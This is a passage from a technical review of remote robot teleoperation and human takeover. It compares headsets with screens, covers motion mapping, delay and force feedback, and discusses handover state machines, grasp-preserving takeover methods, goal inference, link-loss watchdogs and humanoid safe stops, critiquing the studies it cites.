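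Dincer, Zaremski and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-View 3D Telepresence System for XR Robot Teleoperation*, compared several displays on the same tasks. Their 31 participants moved one robot arm by hand while an identical arm copied it. Wearing a headset throughout, they inserted cups into other cups, stacked T-shaped blocks and placed a loop over a stand, using four displays:

- flat video from four cameras, on floating screens
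- stereo video from above the robot
- a point cloud of about 75,000 dots, updated ten times a second
- the same point cloud plus a small window of video from the robot's wrist

Participants succeeded most often and worked fastest with the point cloud and wrist video together, while flat video led to the most failures and the slowest times. They found the point cloud fuzzy at the edges but good for seeing where everything was, and the wrist video gave them the detail they needed for gripping.

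The result is weaker evidence against stereo video than it seems. The software drew the point cloud over the arm the participant was holding, so the hand and the picture lined up. With stereo video, participants never saw the arm they were moving, and Dincer and colleagues think this mismatch explains much of the difference. The stereo camera also seems to have stayed fixed instead of following the participant's head. A good rule from the experiment is to draw the robot's gripper where the operator's hand is, which is also possible with ordinary hand controllers.

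### From the operator's hand to the robot's joints

A robot's arm is rarely the same length as the operator's, so copying the hand's exact position would leave parts of the robot's reach unusable. A common solution is to copy changes in position. Let *y*₀ and *x*₀ be the positions of the hand and the gripper when the operator engages control, and *y* the hand's position now. The software then sends the gripper to

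*x* = *x*₀ + *s*(*y* − *y*₀).

The number *s* scales the motion, so at *s* = 0.5, moving the hand 10 cm moves the gripper 5 cm, which helps with delicate work. When the operator runs out of room, they can disengage, bring the hand back and engage again, much as people lift a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. Because the robot follows only changes in the hand's pose, the operator's hands don't have to match the robot's pose exactly at the start of a takeover, though the mismatch still needs care during the handover.

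The software must then find joint angles that put the gripper in the right position and orientation, a calculation called inverse kinematics. Position and orientation together take six numbers to specify, so an arm with seven joints usually has infinitely many solutions. Similarly, a person with one palm flat on a table can still swing the elbow. Moyen, Krohn and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Embodiment in Intuitive Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation*, used this freedom to favour arm postures from which the robot could easily keep moving.

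The software can also miscalculate the arm's joint angles. LeMasurier and colleagues had earlier built a mode in which the robot directly mimicked the operator's arm. It was very fast, but the software sometimes chose odd joint angles or moved the arm needlessly close to an obstacle, and the operator could not stop it beforehand. An operator watching the gripper may not notice where the elbow is going.

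A control device with the same joint layout as the robot removes the need for this calculation. In *Vision in Action*, the operator uses a full-size exoskeleton whose joints correspond one to one with the robot's. This lets the operator control the robot's elbow as well as its hand, but a service with several kinds of robot might need an exoskeleton for each.

The operator and the robot can also be mismatched in speed. *Static Is Not Enough* (2026) compared VR control with a 3D mouse, a knob that the user pushes and twists, in an experiment with 25 people. VR was faster in every task and less demanding. But in a task that involved pulling a piece of paper, people using VR often managed the pull but triggered the robot's speed limit, because their arms could move faster than the robot was allowed to.

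### What force feedback adds

When the gripper meets a table, the operator's hand keeps going because nothing stops it. Many controllers treat the gap between the commanded and actual positions like a stretched spring, so the robot pushes harder as the hand moves further. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, a hand 2 cm past the surface makes the robot press with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, but on video this looks the same as a light touch.

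With force feedback, motors in the operator's device push back on the hand in proportion to the force at the gripper. The operator can then feel when to stop pressing or that a drawer has jammed. This helps most where the cameras can't see the contact, such as inside a socket. The vibrating straps that Vats and colleagues put on their participants are a cheaper alternative that can signal contact but can't stop the operator's hand.

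Delay quickly undermines force feedback. If the operator's hand moves at 10 cm/s and the round trip takes 200 ms, the hand has moved 2 cm past the point of contact by the time the operator feels it, and the robot will press with 10 newtons. At 500 ms, it will press with 25 newtons. Over a long connection, the robot should therefore limit its own contact force, whatever the operator's device can do.

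Sound is much easier to add. Participants in the experiment by Moyen and colleagues felt less present in a practice simulation, partly because it was silent. They could hear the real robot working because it was in the same room. A remote operator would need a microphone on the robot to hear it.

### Headsets compared with screens

Two recent experiments compared a headset with a screen for operating robots that drive around and handle objects, and reached opposite results. Vats and colleagues had 30 people use a robot to move a plastic cylinder from a table to a shelf. Moyen and colleagues had 20 people drive a robot around a kitchen to open a drawer, fetch a bottle, drop it in, close the drawer and park.

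| | Vats and colleagues | Moyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| View in the headset | Virtual copy of the room | Stereo video, from a choice of three cameras |
| View without it | Three camera feeds on a screen | Three camera feeds on a screen, plus the room itself |
| Hand controls | Hand tracking with the headset, keyboard and joystick with the screen | The same for both |
| Time | 68.7 s with the headset, 95.0 s with the screen | 142 s longer with the headset |
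| Success | Everyone succeeded with both | No significant difference |
| Workload | Lower with the headset | Higher with the headset |

Vats and colleagues acknowledge that the favourable result is confounded, because the headset came with better controls as well as a better view. Controls alone can make a large difference. *RoboTurk* (2018) reports that people took 151 seconds on a picking task with a keyboard, 113 with a 3D mouse, 90 with a phone and 79 with a VR controller. The phone was almost as fast as the VR controller, so some of the benefit people credit to VR may be available without a headset.

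The view probably mattered too. Vats and colleagues also had everyone do the task in person, which took 72.1 seconds with the same keyboard and joystick as in the screen condition. Seeing the robot directly instead of through three cameras seems to have saved about 23 seconds. People wearing the headset did as well as people in the room.

However, the virtual copy was about as good as such a view can get, because it relied on motion capture and a hand-built model of the room. A household robot in a stranger's kitchen would have neither. The advantage also shrank with practice, from 33 seconds on the second attempt to 20 on the third, because people were still improving with the screen. Professional operators, with hundreds of hours of practice, might gain much less.

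After the first attempt, 90% of the trials with the headset needed no help from a technician, compared with 67% of those with the screen. For a takeover service, this result may matter more than speed, because a robot in someone's home has no technician standing next to it.

The adverse result is also hard to apply to real takeovers because Moyen and colleagues let people in the screen condition look around the room, which a remote operator can't do. The extra 142 seconds therefore overstate how much a headset slows people down compared with a screen alone. Moyen and colleagues attribute the delay to limited depth perception, even though the headset showed stereo video. The control method mattered at least as much as the display. People who controlled the robot's base separately from its arm finished 169 seconds faster than those who used a single controller for the whole body.

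I think the two results are fairly compatible. A headset helps when it shows an accurate scene that responds immediately, and it can easily be worse than a screen when it shows only delayed, grainy video. But no experiment here has compared both kinds of view, in the same headset, with the same screen.

The evidence on headsets versus screens is thinner for navigation. Moyen and colleagues cite work by LeMasurier's group in which people had better spatial awareness with VR than with a flat interface but took longer to complete the tasks. In the maze experiment by Zaman and colleagues, all 17 participants wore a headset, so it compared only ways of using one. Participants finished faster, touched the walls less and reported a lower workload when they aimed the camera by turning their heads than when they used a joystick. Walking on a treadmill to drive the robot was less successful. Participants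 performed best when they steered with a joystick and looked around by turning their heads, so using more of the body to control the robot doesn't always help.

Simulator sickness varied just as much. It stayed low in the maze, but in the kitchen Moyen and colleagues put it on the border between significant and concerning. They expect shorter video delays and higher resolution to reduce it. It was minimal in their practice simulation, where people spent less time. Dincer and colleagues heard more reports of dizziness with stereo video than with the point cloud. All these sessions lasted at most a couple of hours, including breaks and questionnaires, so they don't show how an operator would feel after a full shift.

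### The ANA Avatar XPRIZE

The ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a $10 million competition, tested whole telepresence systems on people who had never used them. Seventeen teams from ten countries took part in the finals in Long Beach, California, in November 2022. Under the rules described in *Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation* (2023), by the winning team, NimbRo, each team had 45 minutes to train a judge. The judge then had up to 25 minutes to complete ten tasks through the robot from a room where they could not see or hear it directly.

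In the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a team could earn ten points for completing tasks and five for how the experience felt to two judges, one who operated the robot and one who met it. According to *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition Advanced Immersive Telepresence Systems* (2023), four teams completed all ten tasks, and the average experience score was 4.5. Two of the four also had perfect experience scores, giving each 15 points, so completion time decided the winner. The team in 11th place, Avatar-Hubo, completed six tasks and scored 9.5. Operator judges deducted points more often than the judges who met the robots.

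The finals are good evidence that a novice can do varied work through an excellent system after less than an hour of training. They are weaker evidence about operation over long distances, because the robots used the venue's own Wi-Fi (*NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition*, 2023). The judges also started each run from the beginning, whereas an operator who takes over from a robot may have to start mid-task, for example with the arm halfway into a cupboard.

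### What delay does to direct control

An operator who controls movements directly steers using delayed images. At 0.5 m/s and a delay of half a second, the robot is 25 cm ahead of where the operator sees it. If it drifts left, the operator corrects to the right, sees no change yet and corrects again. Both corrections then take effect, and the robot swings too far. *Understanding and Mitigating Network Latency Effect on Teleoperated-Robot with Extended Reality* (2025) describes how users put off their next movement when the robot does not move as they intended.

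Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, looked for the point at which delay starts to affect operators. Ten people controlled a mobile robot with delays of 0 to 500 ms while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The activity first changed significantly at delays between 100 and 200 ms. Above 400 ms it levelled off, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign that the operators had reached the limit of their mental capacity. The sample is small, and brain activity is only an indirect sign of how well somebody drives. Still, the upper threshold agrees with *XR Prototyping of Mixed Reality Visualizations* (2024), which, citing earlier work, describes delays of 400 to 500 ms as already tiring and says longer ones can make control infeasible.

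A commercial service could expect delays uncomfortably close to these thresholds. A signal's round trip through fibre to a robot 10,000 km away takes 100 ms, and cameras, compression and motors could easily add another 100 or 200. Infrequent updates cause similar problems. Moyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which reducing the control rate from 50 to 5 commands a second made tasks take 62% longer.

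The simplest remedy is to move and wait. The operator makes a short movement, stops until the picture shows the result, and then makes the next one. This prevents overcorrection at any delay, provided the scene stays still, but each movement adds one round-trip delay to the task. Jetter, Raule and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dynamic Autonomy Through Variable Levels of Immersion and Control (MIDA-VIC)*, give round-trip delays of 5 to 14 seconds for the Moon and up to 40 minutes for Mars. A grasp that needs 20 short movements would therefore take 10 seconds longer at a half-second delay, and 100 to 280 seconds longer on the Moon.

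A predictive display lets the operator keep moving despite the video delay. *XR Prototyping of Mixed Reality Visualizations* describes an early version, the "phantom robot", in which operators controlled a virtual copy of the robot overlaid on the delayed video. The copy responds immediately, and the real robot follows. Software can predict the robot's own movement well because it receives the commands. Predicting whether a cup will slip or a child will walk past is much harder, so the display is least reliable during contact and around people.

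The third remedy is to command goals rather than motions, as in the interface by LeMasurier and colleagues. The operator then waits out the delay once per goal instead of at every small correction. Operators of the Mars rover Curiosity could choose how much to delegate. They could set how far each wheel turned, have the rover drive along an arc, or give it a destination and let it find a path.

Delegation is a problem in a takeover, since the operator takes over because the robot's software could not handle the situation. If the robot failed to detect a wine glass, its planner may route the arm through the glass on the way to the operator's goal. An operator who commands the robot by setting goals therefore needs to know which parts of the software still work.

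### Knowing what the robot got wrong

Even a perfect view of the kitchen shows the operator the glass but not the gap in the robot's data. *Cognitive Telepresence in Human-Robot Interactions* (Harutyunyan, Manohar and colleagues, 2012) proposes a separate goal for interfaces, called cognitive telepresence. It is the user's comprehension of, and control over, the robot's "cognition", meaning its model of the world, its goal, its decisions and the algorithms that produce them. Comprehension in this sense depends on how accurately the operator understands the robot's model, whereas ordinary situation awareness depends on how accurately the operator understands the world itself.

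Agreement between the operator's and the robot's models of a scene can be measured as the number of items on which the models agree, divided by the number of items that appear in either. If the operator and the robot together list six objects in a kitchen and give the same label and position for three of them, the agreement is 3/6, or 0.5. An interface can then be judged by how quickly it lets an operator find and correct the other three.

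Harutyunyan and colleagues had 20 people supervise a simulated robot that cleared land mines. The robot moved without error but confused mines with stones and overlooked some threats. Each person used one of five interfaces. The simplest showed a plain map. The most advanced displayed the robot's labels and known threats, and let users correct them and adjust the rule the robot used to tell mines from stones.

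The simulation paused occasionally for questions. People always identified objects correctly, whichever interface they used. Those with the plain map rarely knew how the robot had classified an object. People with the two most advanced interfaces almost always knew, and they also finished significantly faster. Those who could adjust the rule typically did so on the first of three simulated days, after which the robot no longer confused mines with stones.

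The plain map displayed none of the robot's labels, so the low scores with it are hardly surprising, and each interface had only four users. The experiment still shows that an operator can have one of the two kinds of knowledge and none of the other. It also shows that cognitive telepresence doesn't require a headset, since it used a map on a screen.

But VR can make the same errors easier to see. In *What You See Is (not) What You Get*, Wozniak, Stower and colleagues (2023) built a virtual scene containing only the objects the robot had detected. The user can project the real camera image onto the virtual table, and any object in the image without a virtual counterpart is one the robot missed. The user can move the robot's camera for a better look, or add the missing object by choosing a match from a menu and placing it in the scene. The planner then avoids that object, even after the operator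 has left.

Wozniak and colleagues planned to compare this system with a screen in an experiment with 50 people. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) mentions a study in which people used VR to correct perception errors. They found VR more immersive and enjoyable than a screen and preferred it, though a preference is weaker evidence than a count of corrected errors.

Both systems also depend on software that keeps an explicit list of objects and a planned path. A vision-language-action model typically has neither, so an interface could display its next few movements and perhaps a failure score, but not an object label that the operator could recognize as wrong, such as "stone" for a mine. An operator who takes over from such a model may be able to see what it was about to do but have no way to find out why. Correcting the model is harder still because there is no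 entry to edit, so the operator may have to do the task by hand.

### Varying immersion together with autonomy

If different takeovers need different views, the interface could change along with the level of autonomy. This is the idea behind MIDA-VIC, a 2025 proposal by Jetter and colleagues for teams that control robots in space. It has two independent scales, immersion and control. Immersion ranges from a flat screen to full VR, and control ranges from commanding single motors to assigning tasks in everyday language. Each team member picks a point on each scale and can change it at any time. The robot can also request help and recommend a combination for the current situation.

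When an autonomous function fails, they expect operators to turn first to a conventional screen with sensor readings, logs and precise controls, which is the best place to find out what went wrong. They reserve the immersive headset view with direct control for jobs where depth matters, such as picking up a rock sample among obstacles. Similarly, the operator of a household robot that stalled at the dishwasher would diagnose the problem on a screen and put on the headset only if the job needed direct control.

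MIDA-VIC, by Jetter and colleagues, is a position paper with no experiment. The mixed results for headsets give some support to the idea of varying immersion, but not to any particular rule for when to change it. A robot that suggests the wrong view would slow the operator down, as a badly timed switch of autonomy does.

In earlier research, they also found that team members using different levels of immersion at the same time struggled to keep track of what the others were seeing and doing. Some teams tried to avoid mixing levels and performed worse as a result. This problem would affect a service in which a supervisor at a screen advises a colleague in a headset, but not a lone operator.

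## Handing control over, and keeping the robot safe in between

During part of a handover, neither the robot's software nor the operator can safely control the robot. For example, the software may have set off an alarm while the operator is still putting on a headset. The robot needs something safe to do in the meantime, and the designer has to decide exactly when control transfers.

Engineers usually write the rules for handing over control as a state machine, which is a list of states with a condition for each move between them. A remote takeover needs four states: working autonomously, waiting in a safe state, under human control, and returning to autonomy while the operator still watches.

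| From | To | Condition | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Waiting | A detector sounds an alarm, or an operator requests control | The robot must reach the safe state before it can do harm |
| Waiting | Human control | One operator has a working link, has looked around and accepts control | As long as the robot can hold the safe state |
| Waiting | A more lasting safe state, such as sitting down | Nobody has accepted control | Depends on battery, heat and load |
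| Human control | Waiting | The operator pauses, or the link goes quiet | Depends on how far the robot can safely move without new commands |
| Human control | Returning | The operator confirms the next goal, and the robot passes its own checks | None |
| Returning | Autonomous | The robot gets past the kind of step at which it failed | Long enough to include that step |
| Returning | Human control | The operator objects, or the alarm sounds again | Immediate |

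The order largely follows a process that experts on remotely operated cars described in interviews for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025). The car notifies the operator while already performing a "minimal risk maneuver". The operator connects and assesses the situation, but takes over only once the car has reached a safe state, usually a standstill. After handing control back, the operator watches the car drive itself before disconnecting.

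The failure detectors described earlier give so little warning that the robot can rarely skip the waiting state. A direct handover is realistic only if the operator is already connected and watching. Otherwise, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, the robot needs a safe way to wait.

Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues collected 361 requirements from 14 standards, technical reports and papers for *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026). According to their taxonomy, a procedure for transferring control should specify the system's state before and after the transfer. If the transfer fails, the robot should stay in a safe state and alert the operator. They also want designers to settle in advance who stabilises the robot, who diagnoses the fault and who decides what happens next. In a remote takeover, the robot has to stabilise itself because the operator takes over too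 late to do it.

The state machine also has to prevent two parties from sending commands at once. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, part of the software for the four-legged robot Spot, does this with a "lease" that a program must own to control the robot. The owner sends regular signals to keep the lease. If the signals stop for long enough, the lease goes stale and another program can acquire it. Without a rule like this, the software that failed could keep moving the robot's arm after the operator takes over.

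### Why the operator is slow at first

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied people who supervise automated industrial plants. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator therefore gets the hard cases with less practice, because the automation does the routine work. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. A person who isn't controlling a process loses track of its current state and eventually loses the skill of controlling it.

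Bainbridge notes that physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator can change a plant's output with few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. When an inexperienced operator makes the change, the output swings above and below the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

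Operators lose track of the current state much faster. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up predictions and decisions they would need later, which takes longer than reading the dials. An operator who must act at once has to rely on minimal information.

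Remote operators who take many calls a day would probably keep their manual skills, unlike the people Bainbridge described. But they answer calls from robots they weren't following, in rooms they may never have seen. Having them watch one robot all day wouldn't solve this, because even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. As robots improve, calls will become rarer and harder, and operators will lose practice. Bainbridge recommends a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training. She adds that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

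Robot researchers have measured when operators step in. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), for example, recorded how close to planned failures people intervened while supervising a simulated robot exploring a tunnel. There seem to be no measurements of how long an operator takes to regain situation awareness after taking over a robot. The nearest evidence comes from drivers of partly automated cars, who have the advantage of sitting in the vehicle.

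Driving researchers usually measure takeover time, which *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines as the interval between the takeover request and the driver's first conscious input. This is a poor measure of awareness, since a driver can grab the wheel without knowing what is ahead. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which drivers had 4 to 6 seconds' warning of fog. The amount of warning made no significant difference, apparently because the drivers reacted at once without assessing the situation. In another experiment, people generally preferred to get an explanation 30 seconds before the critical moment and the takeover request 15 seconds before it. According to the paper, drone operators would probably benefit from early alerts too, and would have more information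 to take in.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) used recordings of ordinary driving to measure time to collision, which is the distance to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers where the driver was still approaching the car in front, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after they took control.

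Drivers' slow reactions only partly explain the result. People take over because a situation is getting worse, and a car needs time to slow down however quickly they brake. The result still shows that danger can keep growing after a human takes control, so a system shouldn't treat the takeover as the end of an emergency.

A remote operator starts with less awareness of the scene than a driver does. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) points out that understanding a scene and predicting what will happen both depend on perceiving it first, which is harder at a distance. The ten seconds assumed earlier for connecting and looking around is a guess, and could easily be too short for a cluttered kitchen.

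Operators don't always take the time they need. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), an analysis of 16 search-and-rescue missions with real robots, quotes an operator whose robot was reaching its waypoint reasonably well. The operator thought it was too slow, took over, and drove it into a branch at full speed. A household service could keep the controls locked for a few seconds while the operator looks around. This pause has almost no downside when the robot is already in a safe state.

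### The jump at the moment of takeover

An operator who understands the scene perfectly can still ruin the task as soon as they take control. Suppose a robot is holding a drill with its thumb and forefinger 4 cm apart around the handle, while the operator's hand is open with the fingertips 10 cm apart. If the software copies the operator's hand pose, the robot's fingers open to 10 cm and the drill falls.

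Moving gradually to the operator's pose keeps an arm from lurching, but a hand that opened gradually from 4 cm to 10 cm would still drop the drill. The arms of the telepresence robot in *NimbRo Avatar* (2021) hold their pose when communication breaks, then move smoothly to the operator's pose when commands resume. After a safety stop, according to *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition*, the operator also sees a 3D model of the arm while it restarts, as a sign to wait.

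An arm can avoid the jump by following only changes in the operator's hand position, as described earlier. Fingers are harder because they have many joints, and a grasp depends on exactly how the fingertips face each other. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, found a way to apply the same principle to them. Let *h* be the line from the operator's wrist to one fingertip, scaled to the size of the robot's hand, and let *r* be the same line on the robot. When the operator presses a foot pedal to take over, the software records both as *h*₀ and *r*₀. At every later moment *t* it aims for

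*r_t* = *r*₀ + (*h_t* − *h*₀).

At the moment of takeover the bracketed term is zero, so the robot's grip on the drill stays at 4 cm until the operator moves their fingers. If they close their fingers by 1 cm, the commanded grip becomes 3 cm and the robot squeezes the handle harder.

The robot's hand can't always reproduce these changes exactly, so at each step the software searches for the joint angles that come closest. It penalises angles that would bring parts of the hand too close together or that change abruptly from the previous step. As the operator starts to pinch, it also gives more weight to the line between thumb and fingertip, because small errors could otherwise leave the robot's fingertips slightly out of line and let a small part slip out.

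With this method, an operator whose hand is already fully open at the takeover can't open it any further to let go of the drill. They have to disengage, close their hand and engage again.

For the arms, Li and colleagues' software instead turns each movement of the operator's wrist into a brief extra velocity and adds it to the movement the robot's own controller has planned. When the wrist stops, the addition fades to zero. The operator can therefore either take over fully or nudge the robot while its controller keeps running, a form of shared control.

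### How well Hand-in-the-Loop works

The test platform had 56 joints, in two arms with seven joints each and two hands with 21 each. The operators wore motion-capture gloves with a VR controller mounted on the back of each hand. Li and colleagues compared their method with three others:

- Direct switching copies the pose of the operator's hand from the moment of takeover.
- Delta commands start from the robot's pose and add whatever changes the ordinary teleoperation software calculates for each joint.
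- Jacobian mapping converts each small fingertip movement into small joint movements, without checking the shape of the whole grasp.

The first experiment measured the jump. The robot held a drill or a bread clip while an operator took control three times per trial, with ten trials for each object and method. Direct switching often made the robot drop the object or release the drill's trigger. With Hand-in-the-Loop, the robot kept nearly all its grasps, and the only failure with the bread clip was caused by the operator's actions after a successful takeover.

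Li and colleagues advertise a 99.8% reduction in jitter compared with direct switching. This figure is the reduction in the average jump for the bread clip, which the robot held with a fairly open hand. For the drill, the reduction calculated from their averages is 99.0%, and Jacobian mapping did about as well, so a smooth start isn't unique to the new method.

The bigger differences appeared in the second experiment, which tested how well people could work after a takeover. Two operators each did five trials with every method, starting each trial already in control.

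| Method | Placing small parts: mean time | Placing small parts: failed grasps | Drill: mean time | Drill: trigger pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian mapping | 68.0 s | 14 | 19.4 s | 7 of 10 |
| Delta commands | 56.7 s | 9 | 17.3 s | 8 of 10 |
| Direct switching | 52.9 s | 8 | 15.5 s | 10 of 10 |
| Hand-in-the-Loop | 42.8 s | 1 | 14.4 s | 8 of 10 |

The other two main figures come from the trials with small parts. Failed grasps fell from eight to one, or 87.5%, and mean time fell by 19.1%. Neither figure is precise, because each method had only ten trials. Most of the time saving also came from one person, who finished about 16 seconds faster than with direct switching, while the other finished only about 4 seconds faster.

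Direct switching worked better for pressing the drill's trigger. Li and colleagues explain that their method maps finger movements slightly differently, and that operators sometimes needed a little time to adapt because they couldn't feel the trigger. A service might get both advantages by following changes in the operator's finger position while the robot is holding something, then copying the operator's hand directly once the robot's hand is empty and the operator has matched its pose.

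Li and colleagues also used the takeovers to train the robot. They trained a controller on 20 hours of teleoperation, then trained copies of it further on the same data plus one extra hour, varying the kind of extra data between copies. Controllers that learned from an hour of takeovers scored on average 19% higher on three long tasks than those that learned from an hour of new ordinary teleoperation. The best results generally came from takeovers in which the operator only nudged the robot. The size of the gain is uncertain because each controller had only ten test attempts. The test is also little help in judging the value of a smooth start, because no controller learned from takeovers made by direct switching.

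### Giving control back

When the operator has finished, the robot's software has to continue from a situation it did not create. Many learned controllers take instructions in words, so the operator could tell it what to do next. The system in *I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead infers the instruction from what the operator has been doing.

The VIM model takes four pairs of images from cameras at the front and on the robot's wrist, spread over the time since the operator took control. It describes the current action, such as "pick up the apple", and the goal it serves. Both are necessary because picking up an apple doesn't show whether it should go on a plate, in a basket or to a person. If the goal is right, the operator approves it, and it becomes the instruction for a vision-language-action model that finishes the task. If the operator takes over again, the software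 measures their hand movements from the new starting pose, as Hand-in-the-Loop does.

Jia and colleagues trained VIM on robot recordings from a collection of 6,600 that they had labelled with actions and goals. In one test on new recordings, they ranked 539 possible goals by how close each was to VIM's description. The correct goal was in the top ten 79% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. VIM did worse on actions and goals whose descriptions were not in its training data, but still outperformed the other models.

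The next test used a real robot arm on five tasks, with five trials of each. Operators spent 34.6% less time driving the arm when VIM inferred the goal than when GPT-4o did, and 39.8% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. VIM also took 0.7 to 0.8 seconds per answer, compared with about 2 to 3.5 seconds for the GPT models. Neither GPT model inferred a usable goal for sweeping up trash, so operators using them had to drive the arm manually for that whole task.

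These savings are relative to other ways of guessing the goal. A more useful comparison for a takeover service would be with an operator who says "put the apple in the basket", which takes about two seconds, but Jia and colleagues didn't test that. They also mention that the robot worked more slowly than a skilled operator, so operators who spent less time driving didn't always finish sooner. The operator's approval matters because VIM doesn't give a reliable estimate of its own confidence.

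The operator's approval establishes what the robot should do, but not whether it can do it. Jia and colleagues had trained their robot on at least 100 demonstrations of each task, and the operator began the task intending to hand it over. A real takeover, by contrast, usually comes just after the software has failed at something. *Physical AI* describes a training method with a stricter rule, under which the robot gets control back only when its proposed action agrees with the human's and its estimated risk has fallen below a second threshold.

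Setting this second threshold lower than the first prevents control from bouncing back and forth. Suppose a human takes over when the estimated risk exceeds 30% and the robot resumes only when the risk falls below 10%. A robot whose risk wavers around 30% will then stay under human control. Agreement between the robot and the operator is also easy to check, because the software can keep proposing movements in the background while the operator drives. But they may agree on how to carry a cup across the room and still disagree about how to grasp it. The operator should therefore keep watching until the robot has got through a step like the one that went wrong. *Physical AI* also warns that this method estimates the risk of failing the task, not the risk of hurting somebody.

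Robots need a more deliberate procedure after a safety stop. One standard collected by Mavridou and colleagues allows a robot to resume after a failure only when somebody restarts it from outside the shared workspace. A remote operator is always outside, but may see less of the room than someone at the door. For a home robot, it would make sense to ask someone in the home to confirm that the area is clear before restarting it.

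### When nobody answers or the link drops

If no new commands arrive, the robot can't directly tell whether the link is broken or the operator is keeping still. The usual solution is a heartbeat, a short message that the operator's computer sends at regular intervals. A timer on the robot, called a watchdog, triggers a fallback if the messages stop. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* also sends a new number with each reply and requires the right response to it in the next message. This shows that the program at the other end is still running properly, because repeating an old message doesn't reset the timer.

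*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a robot that went out of range just before a stop command reached it, so its motor controller kept executing the last command it had received. A watchdog on the motor controller itself prevents this, even if every other computer on the robot has lost contact or crashed. The researchers also made the operator hold down a button to keep the robot moving, so letting go stopped it.

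A short timeout stops the robot sooner but causes more needless stops. Suppose the operator's computer sends ten heartbeats a second and the network loses one in ten at random. A robot that stops after three missed heartbeats in a row will stop needlessly about every two minutes. If it waits for five, it will stop needlessly about every three hours, but at 0.5 m/s it will travel another 10 cm before it reacts. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so a service may need a longer timeout than in this example.

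A robot that loses contact with its operator can go through intermediate steps before switching off. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* gives an example for Spot. Ten seconds after the last check-in, the robot records the event. At 15 seconds it starts walking back the way it came, at 25 its motors go off, and at 60 the whole robot shuts down. Walking back may restore the connection, and a new check-in resets the timer. But Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* warns that letting Spot walk back by itself can make things worse in some environments. Spot's standard response is to sit down and power off.

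A similar sequence works when the link is fine but every operator is busy. A household robot holding a hot pan might first stand still and call for help. If nobody has answered after a minute, it could put the pan on a clear surface and then sit down. *Physical AI* recommends ordering the options so that none relies on a component that has failed. If the robot's cameras are faulty, for example, it can't safely look for a clear surface. The survey also cautions that an alert alone doesn't make a robot safe.

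Losing the link is especially dangerous while a human is driving, since the operator may have taken over because the software couldn't cope. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) discusses the extreme case of a remotely driven car that cannot drive itself. If the connection drops, nobody is driving, and the paper argues that braking immediately is simple but unsafe.

A robot needs local collision protection that keeps working whoever is in control. The arms in *NimbRo Avatar* detect excessive force or speed and hold their position without waiting for the operator. This protection should be independent of the controller that failed, or it may miss the obstacles that controller missed.

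### Why a walking robot can't simply cut the power

For many machines, the safest response to a fault is to switch off. A wheeled robot on a level floor rolls or brakes to a halt and stays there without power or computation. In *NimbRo Avatar*, pressing the emergency stop immediately cuts power to the wheeled base, and people can then push the robot out of the way.

A walking robot falls over if its power goes off, but safety standards for machinery assume that a machine without power is safe. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. They compare humanoids with an ordinary industrial emergency stop, in which two monitored switches cut the power. Engineers can calculate that those switches would fail dangerously about once in 700 million hours. A humanoid's safe state is standing still,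 which depends on working motors, sensors and balancing software. Nobody has established a comparable failure rate for that combination.

Ding and colleagues built a small work cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid and cut its connection in four ways, three times each. Every time, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but by the 3/*n* rule, 12 trials without a fall show only that the failure rate is below about 25%.

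The robot's stopping time also determines how close people can safely come. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response time to a person crossing the light barrier at about 1.1 seconds. At the walking speed of 1.6 m/s used in the relevant standard, a person could cover 1.76 m before the robot stopped. The barrier has to be at least that far from the danger, and farther still because the robot may be walking towards the person.

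A sudden stop can cause a fall. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still. Four-legged robots have the same problem on stairs, where, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a fallback that starts mid-stride may not suit the position of the feet and can do harm.

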